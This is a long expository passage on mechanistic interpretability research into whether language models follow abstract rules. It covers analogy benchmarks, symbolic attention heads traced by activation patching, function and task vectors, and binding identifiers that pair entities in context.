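The tests so far avoid meaning, but most prompts are full of it, and a rule over variables should be able to ignore a word's meaning when it is irrelevant. Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, gave problems like this one to university students and several models:

- square => C C C
- rectangle => c c c
- circle => C C
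- oval => ?

The answer is "c c", because a rectangle is a stretched square and an oval is a stretched circle. GPT-4, Claude 3 and the 405-billion-parameter Llama model did about as well as the students on this basic version. When the experimenters reordered the rows, which removes no information, the students did as well as before but all three models did significantly worse. Adding an irrelevant row lowered both the students' and the models' scores by about 25 percentage points, so sensitivity to distractors doesn't by itself distinguish a model from a person.

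The experimenters also removed the words and left only the strings of letters. GPT-4 matched the reference answer about 90 per cent of the time and Claude 3 about 80 per cent, so both could complete the pattern from its form. The same strings would still have been enough when the words on the left were unrelated, such as "banana" and "fireplace". With these unrelated words, the students scored only about 15 points lower than on the basic version. GPT-4 scored about 60 points lower when the rows were in the usual order, and Claude 3 about 50.

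Musker and colleagues conclude that the models, unlike the students, couldn't ignore words that carried no useful information. The models could apply the pattern, since they had completed it without the words, but they failed to pick out which part of the prompt to use. The students made this kind of mistake too when the words were only partly misleading. When the first three words were related and only the last was random ("square", "rectangle", "circle", "lime"), the students scored about 50 points lower than they did without words. Griffiths and colleagues similarly note that knowledge about the world interferes with how both people and language models judge whether an argument is logically valid.

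A version with several pairs could not be solved from the letters alone. "Torso => V" and "shirt => V # V" showed how a body part relates to its clothing, and the solver had to find the string for "hat" from the one for "head". Claude 3 scored about 70 per cent, similar to the students, while GPT-4 and Llama scored about 35, not far above the 25 per cent possible from the strings alone. Three models that had looked equally good on the basic task were thus solving it in ways that didn't generalize equally well.

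More capable models have appeared since, but high accuracy doesn't show that they use the intended rules. OpenAI's o3-preview scored above people on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles about transforming coloured grids. *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) used simpler puzzles of the same kind and asked models to write down the rule behind each solution. Even the best models often described surface shortcuts instead of the puzzle's intended concept. Asking for the rule is a direct way to look for failures of inference, although the rule a model writes down may not be the one that produced its answer. *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) tests analogies between domains that look nothing alike, and still finds a clear gap between people, who solve the problems reliably, and a range of language models.

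## Attention heads that follow abstract rules

A model's wrong answers can show that it lacks a fully general rule, but they reveal little about how it gets other answers right. The strongest evidence for symbolic processing comes from a task that models do well, in which researchers traced the answer to particular attention heads. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) filled ABA and ABB, the two patterns from the experiment with infants, with random English tokens. Each prompt had two complete examples and a third missing its last token. Llama 3 70B gave the right token on 95 per cent of 2,000 prompts. Choosing at random between the two tokens already in the third example would be right half the time.

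Yang and colleagues consider this score by itself strong evidence of symbol processing, because associations between words can't help with random tokens. But a model could also score 95 per cent by using the examples to choose between two fixed copying distances. The answers alone can't rule that out, so most of the study is about what happens inside the model.

### One prompt through three kinds of head

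One of the prompts has these three lines:

- iac ^ ilege ^ iac
- ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
- ks ^ ixe ^

The rule is ABA, so the answer is "ks". Yang and colleagues propose that the model gets there in three stages:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, work at the last token of each complete example. At the second "iac", the query and the keys represent tokens, so the head finds a match at the first "iac" and attends there. The value it reads contains the token's place in the example, not the token itself. What the head writes therefore means roughly "same as the first item", which is the variable A.
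2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, work at the final "^", where the model has to answer. They attend to the last tokens of the two complete examples, read the variable that the first stage wrote there, and write a prediction that A comes next.
3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, also work at the final "^". Their query contains the predicted variable. They attend to the token that fills A in the unfinished example, read "ks" and write it to the residual stream as the answer.

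With ABB examples, the symbol abstraction heads would attend to the second item instead of the first, the prediction would be B, and the retrieval heads would fetch "ixe".

The idea for the first stage came from the abstractor, a modified transformer whose designers made the values independent of the tokens. Llama's design has no such restriction, so it would have had to learn something similar in training. Suppose one of its heads gives 90 per cent of its attention to the first "iac" and 10 per cent to "ilege". Its output is then:

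- 0.9 × "first place" + 0.1 × "second place"

Any other tokens that match equally well would give the same output. But the matching depends on the tokens' vectors, as it does in an induction head. If the tokens in the two places had similar vectors, the weights might be 0.6 and 0.4, and the output would be an ambiguous mixture of A and B.

The third stage works only if the model has already linked the variable A to "ks". Yang and colleagues assume the model does this by adding a tag for the variable to the token's vector, but they did not test this assumption directly.

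### Telling a variable from a token

If patching a head changes the answer, the head might carry the variable A or simply the token "ks". The experimenters separated the two possibilities with two kinds of patch. Both go into the ABA prompt above, but they come from different prompts (shown here without the separators):

| Condition | Prompt that supplies the patch | Its correct answer | Answer if the head carries the variable | Answer if the head carries the token |
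|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tokens in different roles | ilege iac iac / yi ptest ptest / ixe ks | ks | ixe | ks |
| Same rule with different tokens | iac ilege iac / ptest yi ptest / ixe ks | ixe | ks | ixe |

In the first condition, both prompts have the answer "ks" and their examples end in the same tokens, so moving "ks" from one prompt to the other would not change the answer. Moving the variable B into the ABA prompt should change the answer to "ixe", the value of B in that prompt. In the second condition, both prompts follow ABA and differ only in the order of the last two tokens, so the answer should change when a token is moved rather than a variable.

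The score for a patch measures how far it moves the model from "ks" towards "ixe". With L for the model's raw score for a token before the patch and L* for the score afterwards:

- causal mediation score = (L*(ixe) − L*(ks)) − (L(ixe) − L(ks))

Suppose "ks" has a raw score of 15 and "ixe" has 11, and a patch lowers "ks" to 14. The score for "ixe" minus the score for "ks" goes from −4 to −3, so the patch scores 1. Because softmax exponentiates raw scores, "ixe" becomes about 2.7 times as likely relative to "ks" as it was before, though the model would still answer "ks".

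Yang and colleagues first patched whole layers at each position. In the condition with different roles, patches had an effect in early layers at the last token of each example and in middle layers at the final "^". In the condition with different tokens, they had an effect in later layers at the final "^". The three stages predict this order.

They then patched each of the model's 5,120 heads separately. To guard against chance results, they shuffled the measurements from before and after the patch 5,000 times, and counted a head only if its score was higher than the best score of any head in 95 per cent of the shuffles. Fairly few heads passed, again in the predicted order.

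Single heads had modest effects. The largest scores in the 70-billion-parameter model were roughly 0.5 for symbol abstraction heads, 1 for symbolic induction heads and 1.2 for retrieval heads. Even a score of 1.2 multiplies the odds of the other answer over the original by about 3.3, which wouldn't overturn a confident answer. Yang and colleagues call the heads causally sufficient, meaning that patching them shifts the output in the predicted direction. This is a weaker result than a high flip rate, which would mean that the model often gave the other rule's answer.

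### What the heads attend to and represent

The attention patterns largely matched the proposal. At the last token of an example, symbol abstraction heads attended to that example's first item in ABA prompts and its second item in ABB prompts. At the final "^", symbolic induction heads attended to the last items of the complete examples, and retrieval heads attended to the token in the unfinished example that was the answer. The symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads showed these patterns more clearly for the second example than for the first.

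To find out what information the heads carry, the experimenters arranged 40 sets of tokens into prompts in which the same token sometimes filled A and sometimes B. They then measured how similar each head's vectors were across prompts. Two prompts should give similar vectors when they share a variable, whatever the tokens are, if the head represents variables, and when they share a token if it represents tokens. The table shows how well each prediction correlated with the measured similarities, with the variable prediction first.

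| Kind of head | Queries | Keys | Values | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.30 / 0.41 | 0.62 / 0.22 | 0.67 / 0.17 | 0.56 / 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | see below | see below | 0.69 / 0.19 | 0.69 / 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.57 / 0.06 | 0.50 / 0.23 | 0.07 / 0.55 | 0.11 / 0.35 |

The retrieval heads fit the proposal best. Their queries represent variables and their values represent tokens, as expected of heads that look up a variable's value. The keys of the symbol abstraction heads fit less well. They should represent tokens, since the head has to match the third token to an earlier one, but they resemble variables much more than tokens. This may be because the experimenters measured these keys at the first two items of each example, where A is always first and B always second. The keys may mostly represent position, with the token's identity taking up a smaller part of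 the vector.

Yang and colleagues ran a separate experiment on the queries and keys of the symbolic induction heads. An ordinary induction head attends to a position that comes after a certain token, so a symbolic one might attend to a position that comes after a certain variable. It might instead attend to a certain place in the example, such as the last. Both methods lead to the same position with ABA and ABB, so the experiment used four-item rules (AABA, ABCB and ABCC). The correlations were higher for place (0.63 for queries and 0.73 for keys) than for the previous variable (0.33 and 0.29).

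These heads therefore still read a variable, but they seem to find it more by its position in the example than by following a sequence of variables. That position could be "last item", which would still apply if the layout changed, or something closer to "fifth token", which would not. All the prompts had the same spacing, so the experiment can't distinguish the two.

Finally, the experimenters removed heads, starting with the highest-scoring ones. For each of the three kinds, the probability of the correct answer quickly dropped to zero. When they removed low-scoring heads from the same layers or random heads, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to do the same damage. So the model needs these heads for the task. But they didn't report the same ablations on a task that requires copying without a rule, so we can't tell how much of the damage is specific to ABA and ABB. This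 matters most for the retrieval heads, which may well do other copying too.

### Different heads from the ones that copy

Heads that are good at symbolic induction are not generally good at the prefix matching done by the induction heads that Olsson and colleagues found, although those heads' fuzzy matching might produce similar behaviour. Yang and colleagues gave every head a prefix-matching score on repeated random tokens and compared it with the head's score for symbolic induction. The correlation was only 0.13.

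Symbolic induction heads overlapped much more with the heads that produce function vectors, which are activation vectors that carry a task from one prompt to another. That correlation was 0.82. (Both figures are from the first version by Yang and colleagues; the longer version, which names the model as Llama 3.1, gives 0.11 and 0.86.)

The longer version also measured function vectors at the last item of each example instead of at the end of the prompt. At that position, the correlation was 0.47 with symbol abstraction heads and 0.06 with symbolic induction heads. Yang and colleagues infer that the symbol abstraction heads compute the rule for each example, and that the symbolic induction heads then combine these results.

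Because the correlation between the rule-following heads and ordinary induction heads is low, Niu and colleagues were probably testing mostly different heads when they showed that copying gets worse as tokens get rarer. Their result therefore doesn't show that the rule-following heads have the same weakness, and evidence of variables in those heads doesn't show that a model copies by a symbolic algorithm. But both circuits have to match identical tokens and output a token from the prompt, and either step could be less reliable for rare tokens.

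### The circuit in other models

The longer version extends the patching experiments to 12 more models, so the full set ranges from a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters to a Qwen 2.5 model with 72 billion. With ten examples in the prompt, all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models were nearly perfect at the task. They also all had significant heads of all three kinds, in the expected order, so the circuit is not specific to one model or one developer's training data.

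The four GPT-2 models did poorly at the task. They had very few symbol abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB. Yang and colleagues take this as further evidence that the task depends on the circuit, although GPT-2 differs from the newer models in many other ways.

However, the GPT-2 models had heads that passed the tests for symbolic induction and retrieval. If the symbolic induction heads had hardly any variable to read, it is unclear what information they carried. They might have carried a signal favoring the first or the second item that came from somewhere else. Therefore, passing the patching test at the final position is not enough to show that a head belongs to the three-stage circuit.

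A network can also do the task without the full circuit. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) found that small models trained from scratch on the same two rules formed symbol abstraction heads but used a rotation of vectors instead of the other two stages.

### One example or none

Yang and colleagues studied models that had nearly mastered the task. Melissa Wessel, an independent researcher, investigated whether the circuit already exists when a model still fails. Her workshop paper, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, tracks the circuit in three smaller models as the number of examples grows. The clearest case is Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, which got 17 per cent of ABA prompts right with one example and 99 per cent with ten.

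The patching test found all three stages after a single example, and mostly the same heads had the largest effects at every number of examples. Four of Gemma's top five symbolic induction heads stayed in the top five throughout, but only one did in Qwen 3 with 4 billion parameters. The effects of Gemma's heads grew much larger with more examples. On ABB, patching the strongest one scored 0.9 with one example and 7.4 with ten. This means that patching multiplied the odds of the other answer relative to the original by about 2.5 with one example and about 1,600 with ten.

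Wessel then moved the activations themselves. She ran Gemma on a prompt with ten examples, saved the outputs of the significant heads, and patched them into a run on a prompt with one example or none. These are the results for ABA, in per cent, with 200 prompts in each test:

| Heads patched | One example | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 1.0 |
| Symbol abstraction only | 19.5 | not possible |
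| Symbolic induction only | 70.5 | 31.0 |
| Retrieval only | 67.0 | 17.5 |
| All available stages | 87.5 | 56.0 |
| Random other heads | 9.0 | 0.5 |

A prompt without examples, such as "ks ^ ixe ^", contains no rule, so "accuracy" here means giving the answer of the rule in the ten-example prompt. The experimenter could choose that rule. Patches from an ABA prompt moved the model towards "ks", and patches from an ABB prompt moved it towards "ixe" (in 73 per cent of cases). This took only 16 of the model's 208 heads. These results are much closer to a flip rate than the single-head scores were, because Wessel counted final answers.

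The design has a problem, however, because the ten-example prompt ended in the same two tokens as the patched prompt. In the ten-example run, the retrieval heads had already fetched the answer, so patching them could have copied the answer along with the rule. Wessel replies that this would have produced about 99 per cent, as in the original run, whereas patching the retrieval heads alone gave only 67 per cent. This shows that other heads contribute too, but those heads might also carry traces of the answer.

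A function vector largely avoids this problem because it is an average over many prompts, whose tokens can't include the answer to each new prompt. Wessel averaged the outputs of Gemma's 29 significant heads over ten-example prompts that Gemma had answered correctly, then gave Gemma prompts with no examples and added the average to the residual stream at layer 12. ABA accuracy rose from 1 to 86 per cent. Adding random vectors of the same length reduced it to zero.

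She then switched off one stage at a time while adding the vector. Without the symbolic induction heads, the model still got 65 per cent of ABA prompts right, and its accuracy on ABB prompts did not fall. The vector could evidently replace most of what those heads do. Without the retrieval heads, the model got only 13 per cent of ABA prompts right. The three-stage account predicts this, because the model would have the variable but could not look up its value.

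Two details weaken the result somewhat. Wessel multiplied the vector by 25, and at its natural strength it raised accuracy only to 2 per cent. The experiment therefore shows what the later layers can do with a strong signal but doesn't establish how strong the signal normally is. She also doesn't report a control in which she added the vector and removed random heads. Removing nine heads that output tokens from the prompt might hurt any task whose answer is copied from the prompt.

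Wessel concludes that examples strengthen the input to a procedure the model already has, rather than building a new one during the run. The patching results support this for ABA and ABB. They also suggest that a model can fail at a rule its weights can carry out because one example may activate the right heads too weakly to outweigh competing predictions. On this view, Gemma's 17 per cent is a poor measure of which rules the model contains.

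### Traces of the tokens

The heads do not work only with variables, because the tokens in the prompt also affect the outputs of the first two kinds of head. In the similarity experiment, symbol abstraction outputs correlated with the token prediction at 0.24, and the plots for symbolic induction heads showed faint signs of the same pattern.

The variable itself may still be the same whatever the tokens are, because a vector can hold the variable in one part and token information in another. Yang and colleagues looked for a part that doesn't depend on the tokens by training a linear classifier to tell A from B in the heads' outputs, then testing it on prompts with entirely different tokens. It was right 98.6 per cent of the time for symbol abstraction heads and 98.1 per cent for symbolic induction heads, so the outputs encode the variable in almost the same way for all the tokens tested.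 This test can't show whether the later heads read only that part of the vector.

In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues wrote that the model more likely implements an "approximate version" of the three computations than the exact ones. The longer version leaves open whether models implement symbolic processes precisely or only approximate them. Both versions compare the traces of tokens to the way people reason better about some subjects than others, even when the logic is the same.

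Wessel's experiments are a more direct test because they measure how much of the effect remains when the tokens change. She patched the symbolic induction heads from ten-example prompts that followed the same rule as the prompt receiving the patch but shared no tokens with it, so the patch couldn't contain the answer. The table shows ABA accuracy in per cent for prompts with one example.

| Model | No patch | Patch from same tokens | Patch from different tokens | Share of the effect that remains |
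|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 59.5 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 100% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 16.5 | 70.5 | 54.0 | 69% |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 27.0 | 82.5 | 56.0 | 52% |

For Gemma, the last column is (54.0 − 16.5) / (70.5 − 16.5), or 0.69. The same calculation for ABB gives 91 per cent for Llama, 78 for Gemma and 44 for Qwen. Each test has 200 prompts, so Llama's shortfall on ABB is three prompts and could easily be chance.

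In all three models, a patch that contained none of the right tokens made the model follow the rule more often. In Gemma, it more than tripled accuracy. This is good evidence for variable-like representations because the patch could not have simply supplied the answer. But in Gemma and Qwen, a substantial part of the effect depended on the tokens. Wessel suggests that these heads carry both an abstract component and a token-specific one.

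The missing part could have two causes. Traces of the right tokens may have helped the same-token patch, or traces of the wrong tokens may have hurt the different-token patch. Averaging the patch over many prompts with different tokens would cancel most of these traces and show which it was. If the averaged patch did as well as the same-token patch, the wrong tokens must have been interfering. If it did no better than the different-token patch, the right tokens must have been helping.

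Even Llama's full score doesn't establish token invariance. Both prompts drew their tokens at random from the same list of about 72,000 English tokens, so the test compares one random selection with another. A sharper test would patch from prompts with common tokens into prompts with rare ones, and vice versa. Neither Wessel nor Yang and colleagues report how accuracy on ABA and ABB varies with token frequency. But most tokens on such a long list are fairly uncommon, so Llama's 95 per cent suggests that the circuit can work without common words.

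### Two rules and a copied answer

In both rules, the answer is a token from the unfinished example, and A always comes first and B second. Wessel herself describes the task as "essentially a 3-column table with a copy operation". A model could represent A as "whatever comes first in the line", which is much simpler than a variable that could stand for items in changing positions. The test with extra words ("tin small round oak") would help distinguish the two, but neither study varied the spacing.

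Yang and colleagues tested two tasks that go beyond identical tokens. One used letter-string analogies with successor and predecessor rules. In the other, the model had to complete pairs of synonyms or antonyms, such as "lazy : idle" and "energetic : idle". Llama with 70 billion parameters scored between 77.0 and 99.2 per cent. Using patching, the researchers found the same three stages in the same order.

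However, the tasks often relied on different heads. Between the ABA/ABB task and the verbal analogies, scores correlated at 0.08 for symbol abstraction heads, −0.10 for retrieval heads and 0.36 for symbolic induction heads. Within the verbal analogies, symbolic induction scores for synonyms and antonyms correlated at −0.63, so heads that helped with one relation tended not to help with the other. A general symbolic system would use the same components for any rule, but these results look more like several specialized circuits with a similar structure.

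The letter task needed multilayer perceptrons as well as the three kinds of head. Patching the perceptrons had most of its effect after the retrieval heads had acted. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model first fetches the letter and then moves it one step along the alphabet. If so, a model could pick the right letter by its role and still get the step wrong. This fits Gemma's errors on the predecessor rule, which were mainly in the letter it had to change.

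Both studies searched for the heads using mainly prompts that the model had answered correctly. This is a sensible way to look for a mechanism, since a patch can't change a right answer into another one if the model didn't give a right answer. But the circuit therefore describes how the models succeed and explains less about how they fail. The accuracies after Wessel's patches do include prompts that the model originally got wrong.

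Yang and colleagues compared how closely the heads' outputs matched the pattern expected of variables when the 70-billion-parameter model answered correctly and when it answered wrongly. For symbol abstraction heads, the correlation was 0.52 on correct answers and 0.47 on errors. For symbolic induction heads, it fell from 0.63 to 0.49. So even when the model answered wrongly, the first stage had labelled the examples almost as well as usual. The larger drop came when the model combined the labelled examples into a prediction.

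## How models represent the task and keep track of pairings

The rules ABA and ABB need only two variables, and the answer is always a token from the prompt, but other prompts require more. To continue "cat -> Katze; owl -> Eule; dog ->", a model has to represent which of many possible tasks the examples show. To answer a question about several people, it has to keep track of which fact belongs to whom. A symbolic algorithm would need a stored rule to continue the word list and a way to bind values to variables to answer the question. Researchers have found candidates for both inside language models, namely vectors that represent a task and tags that mark which items belong together.

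### Turning examples into a vector

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether a model condenses its examples into one vector and then works from that vector alone. One of their prompts is "Apple -> Red, Lime -> Green, Corn ->", which a model should continue with "Yellow". Their procedure has three steps:

1. Replace "Corn" with a dummy word such as "Plum", run the model, and save the residual stream at the last arrow after a chosen middle layer. This is the task vector. It can't contain the answer for "Corn", because "Corn" wasn't in the prompt.
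2. Run the model again on "Corn ->" alone, without examples.
3. At the same layer, overwrite the residual stream at the arrow with the saved vector, and let the remaining layers produce an answer.

Across 18 tasks and seven models, using a vector in place of the examples in the prompt kept about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy the models had with the examples. Without examples or a vector, they reached only 10 to 20 per cent.

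The later layers also used the vector rather than the examples when the two conflicted. In one test, the prompt's examples turned verbs into the past tense, while the injected vector came from examples that turned "go" into "going". The model performed the vector's task 95 per cent of the time. In another, the prompt's examples returned the last item of a list, while the vector came from examples that returned the first. The model performed the vector's task 78 per cent of the time.

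Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a similar vector from a few attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. For the task of giving a word's opposite, they proceeded as follows:

1. Collect prompts with worked examples of opposites that the model completes correctly. For each head, average its output at the last token over all these prompts.
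2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer show a consistent relation. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
3. Do this for every head on many tasks, and select the heads with the largest average effect. In GPT-J, they chose ten of 448.
4. Add up those heads' averages for the task. The sum is the function vector.

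Writing P for the set of correct prompts for a task, a(p) for the output of head a on prompt p, and S for the selected heads:

- average output of a head: ā = (1/|P|) Σ a(p), summed over the prompts p in P
- effect of a head: probability of the right answer with a(p) replaced by ā − probability without the replacement
- function vector: v = Σ ā, summed over the heads a in S

The experimenters add the vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. The table shows the average percentage accuracy over six tasks, including opposites, capitals and translation into French.

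| Model | Shuffled examples | With vector | No examples | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

These figures include only questions that the model answered correctly with ten proper examples, so they measure how much of its normal ability the vector restores. Selecting the right heads made a large difference. When the group instead added an average of GPT-J's whole residual stream to prompts without examples, accuracy rose only to 9.5 per cent.

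Converted directly into token scores, the vector for capitals favours "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". To test whether this explains the vectors' effect, Todd and colleagues constructed new ones that favoured the same top 100 tokens to the same degree. The substitute for capitals reached 58.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 83.2 for the original, and the substitute for opposites reached 4.8 per cent, compared with 48.2. The original vectors must therefore contain something about the task besides its likely answers.

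However, a function vector identifies a task without containing the procedure for it, much as the name of a function in a computer program is enough to call the function but doesn't include its code. The vector works when added in the early or middle layers but has little effect in the late ones, which suggests that later layers carry out the task. The information that "cold" is the opposite of "hot" is in the model's weights. The vectors for ABA and ABB in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* fit this description, since they had little effect unless the retrieval heads were intact.

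Programs can also combine functions freely, and here the vectors are less reliable. Todd and colleagues calculated a vector for "give the capital of the last country in the list" from three others:

- last capital = last item + first capital − first item

With this vector, GPT-J got 60 per cent of prompts right, compared with 32 per cent when it was given ten worked examples. With a vector made by the same arithmetic for "translate the last word into French", it got 6 per cent right, compared with 45 per cent from examples. A symbolic system that could select the last item and translate a word could also do one after the other.

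Nobody has fully explained how a model computes task vectors. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination, or weighted blend, of the worked examples. If so, the vector may not be a rule that the model has extracted from them.

### The heads that carry the task

Olsson and colleagues had proposed induction heads as the main mechanism of in-context learning, and function-vector heads were now a second candidate. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head an induction score, based on its attention in repeated random sequences, and a function-vector score, based on the test with shuffled answers. In seven models, no head ranked in the top 2 per cent on both scores. In the other five, the two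 top groups overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent.

Heads' induction and function-vector scores were still correlated. In most models, the leading function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the leading induction heads ranked similarly high for function vectors. This complicates ablation, because removing the best induction heads also removes some heads that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ablated induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and vice versa. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten worked examples each.

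In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way did about as little harm as removing random heads, but removing function-vector heads did serious damage. The difference grew with model size, and in the smallest model the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

The result reversed when they measured the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token, as Olsson and colleagues had. Induction heads now mattered more in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models got larger. This agrees with Şahin and colleagues' finding that the loss difference mostly tracks copying. Large models thus seem to need induction heads much less for learning a task from examples than for copying, which Niu and colleagues tested with rare tokens.

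Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven Pythia models through training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, and these scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. The researchers found no heads that changed from function-vector heads to induction heads.

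They suggest that induction heads help the more complex mechanism develop. This would explain the one-way change, but not why some function-vector heads never had a high induction score. They propose testing the idea by removing induction heads during training, and the HAPAX experiment by Şahin and colleagues comes close to that. The HAPAX model copied poorly but learned tasks about as well as an ordinary one, so strong copying is probably not a necessary first step.

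Accuracy on the tasks began to rise when the induction heads appeared, long before the function-vector heads did, so something other than mature function-vector heads must have produced the early gains.

### The same task in another format

An abstract rule for opposites should be the same in a list of word pairs and in a multiple-choice test. Todd and colleagues found some evidence for this. They added GPT-J's function vectors to prompts in 20 other templates, with different labels and separators. Without examples, average accuracy was 40.0 per cent, below the 57.5 per cent in the original format. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. After 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', the model produced the opposite of x 67.7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.3 per cent without the vector.

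These tests show that a vector taken from one format can work in another, but not that a model forms the same vector when the examples come in another format. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) compared the vectors directly. They used seven relations, such as opposites, synonyms and plurals, and presented each as open questions in English, as open questions in French or Spanish, and as multiple-choice questions in English.

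In Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, function vectors from prompts of the same type (open or multiple-choice) had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, although the prompts covered all seven relations. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. Vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. The vectors still grouped by format when the model had to answer with the word itself instead of a letter, so the letter answers don't fully explain the difference.

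Opiełka and colleagues then searched for heads whose outputs did group by relation, whatever the format. They summed the outputs of the best ones and called the result a concept vector. In all four models they tested, the top five heads for concept vectors and the top five for function vectors did not overlap, and the top 20 of each kind had at most four heads in common.

To compare the effects of the two kinds of vector, the group mixed examples of opposites with examples of translation into French, then asked the model about a new word. For "salty", without an added vector, the model gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49 per cent and "sweet" 2 per cent. The table shows which tokens' probabilities rose most, in percentage points, when the group added a vector for opposites.

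| Format that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions, English | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open questions, French | "su" (+31) and "dou" (+27), the beginnings of French opposites | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice, English | an opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

This example is one word in one model, but concept vectors had more consistent effects across formats in all four models. They also adapted to the language of the prompt. When the prompt used Spanish words, vectors from English examples pushed the model towards the Spanish opposite.

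So the concept vectors look more like an abstract rule. They could strengthen a relation that the prompt already showed, but they had almost no effect on prompts without examples. The patching test also never identified the concept heads as a cause of correct answers, even when the experimenters moved activations between formats. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that these heads might detect the relation for other heads to act on, or might be a backup that normally does nothing. For an abstract rule to drive the model's answers, a single representation would need to be both invariant and causal, and the experiments found these properties mainly in different heads.

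The separation may be less complete than the right angles suggest. In the same model, patching a function-vector head from multiple-choice prompts into open English prompts raised the probability of the right answer by up to 23 percentage points. Something in the multiple-choice activations must therefore also work for open questions. (Patching in the other direction gained at most 2 points.)

A small shared component would explain both results. Suppose every function vector is the sum of a task component of length 1 and a format component of length 3, and that all the different components are at right angles. The total length is √(1² + 3²) = √10, so the similarities are:

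- same task in different formats: (1 × 1) / (√10 × √10) = 0.1
- different tasks in the same format: (3 × 3) / (√10 × √10) = 0.9

These values are close to the measured ones, even though each vector contains a task component that is identical in every format. As Opiełka and colleagues argue, a shared representation of the task should show up in the cosine similarity, but a similarity of 0.1 is easy to overlook next to 0.9. A simple way to look for it would be to subtract each format's average vector and compare what remains.

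Like a stored rule, a function vector is separate from the question, applies to words that weren't in the examples, and changes the answer when replaced. But it depends on the format. The whole vector represents something like "opposites in a multiple-choice test", and adding it to another prompt can carry over the brackets. This supports the claim that models have variable-like representations of a task, but counts against the claim that those representations are independent of layout.

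### Tags that pair people with places

A model also needs values to apply a rule to. For example, a model might be told that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and then be asked which city Bob lives in. Its weights can supply the fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but only the prompt connects Bob with Thailand.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that models keep the pairs apart with binding identifiers, which are internal tags that paired items share. The first pair gets tag 0 and the second gets tag 1. The model adds a vector for the tag to the vector for the item:

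- Alice: name(Alice) + n₀, and France: country(France) + c₀
- Bob: name(Bob) + n₁, and Thailand: country(Thailand) + c₁

To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country with the same tag number as Bob, which is Thailand.

This scheme only adds roles and fillers, whereas tensor product representations multiply them. Addition would fail if the model stored everything in one vector, because (Alice + tag 0) + (Bob + tag 1) is the same sum as (Alice + tag 1) + (Bob + tag 0). It can work in a transformer because each name and each country has its own position in the residual stream.

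The main evidence is a swap experiment. Feng and Steinhardt couldn't read the tags directly, so they estimated the difference between them. They averaged the activations at the second country over 500 prompts and subtracted the average at the first. The particular countries roughly cancel out, which leaves c₁ − c₀. They then added this difference to the activations for France and subtracted it from those for Thailand. France now had Bob's tag and Thailand had Alice's, so the model should place Bob in Paris and Alice in Bangkok.

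The table shows the percentage of the time that the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA still chose the original answer. The scoring compared only the two places in the prompt, so guessing would give 50%.

| Tags swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| Countries only | 0 | 3 |
| Names only | 0 | 1 |
| Names and countries | 97 | 99 |
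| Countries only, with random vectors of the same length | 98 | 100 |

Swapping either set of tags reversed at least 97 per cent of the answers, and swapping both sets restored the original answers. The intervention probably didn't just damage the model, because two damaging changes probably wouldn't cancel out.

Other tests suggest that the tags are fairly general. When the experimenters replaced the activations for one country with those from another prompt, the model assigned the new country to the right person and left the other pair alone. When they altered the position information so that the two names traded places, the answers hardly changed. (Moving the countries had a small effect, because the model favoured whichever came later.)

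Tags estimated on one task also worked on others. On a task with three people and three countries, the model was 88 per cent accurate with tags from the same task, 71 per cent with tags from a task about coloured shapes, and only 47 per cent with tags from a task with longer biographical descriptions. With random vectors, it was 31 per cent accurate, about the level of guessing.

Feng and Steinhardt found binding identifiers in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model they studied, and the swaps worked better in larger models. Li and Webb found signs of the same mechanism in small networks trained from scratch. However, Feng and Steinhardt also found that a model used a different method, which they call direct binding, on one question-answering task.

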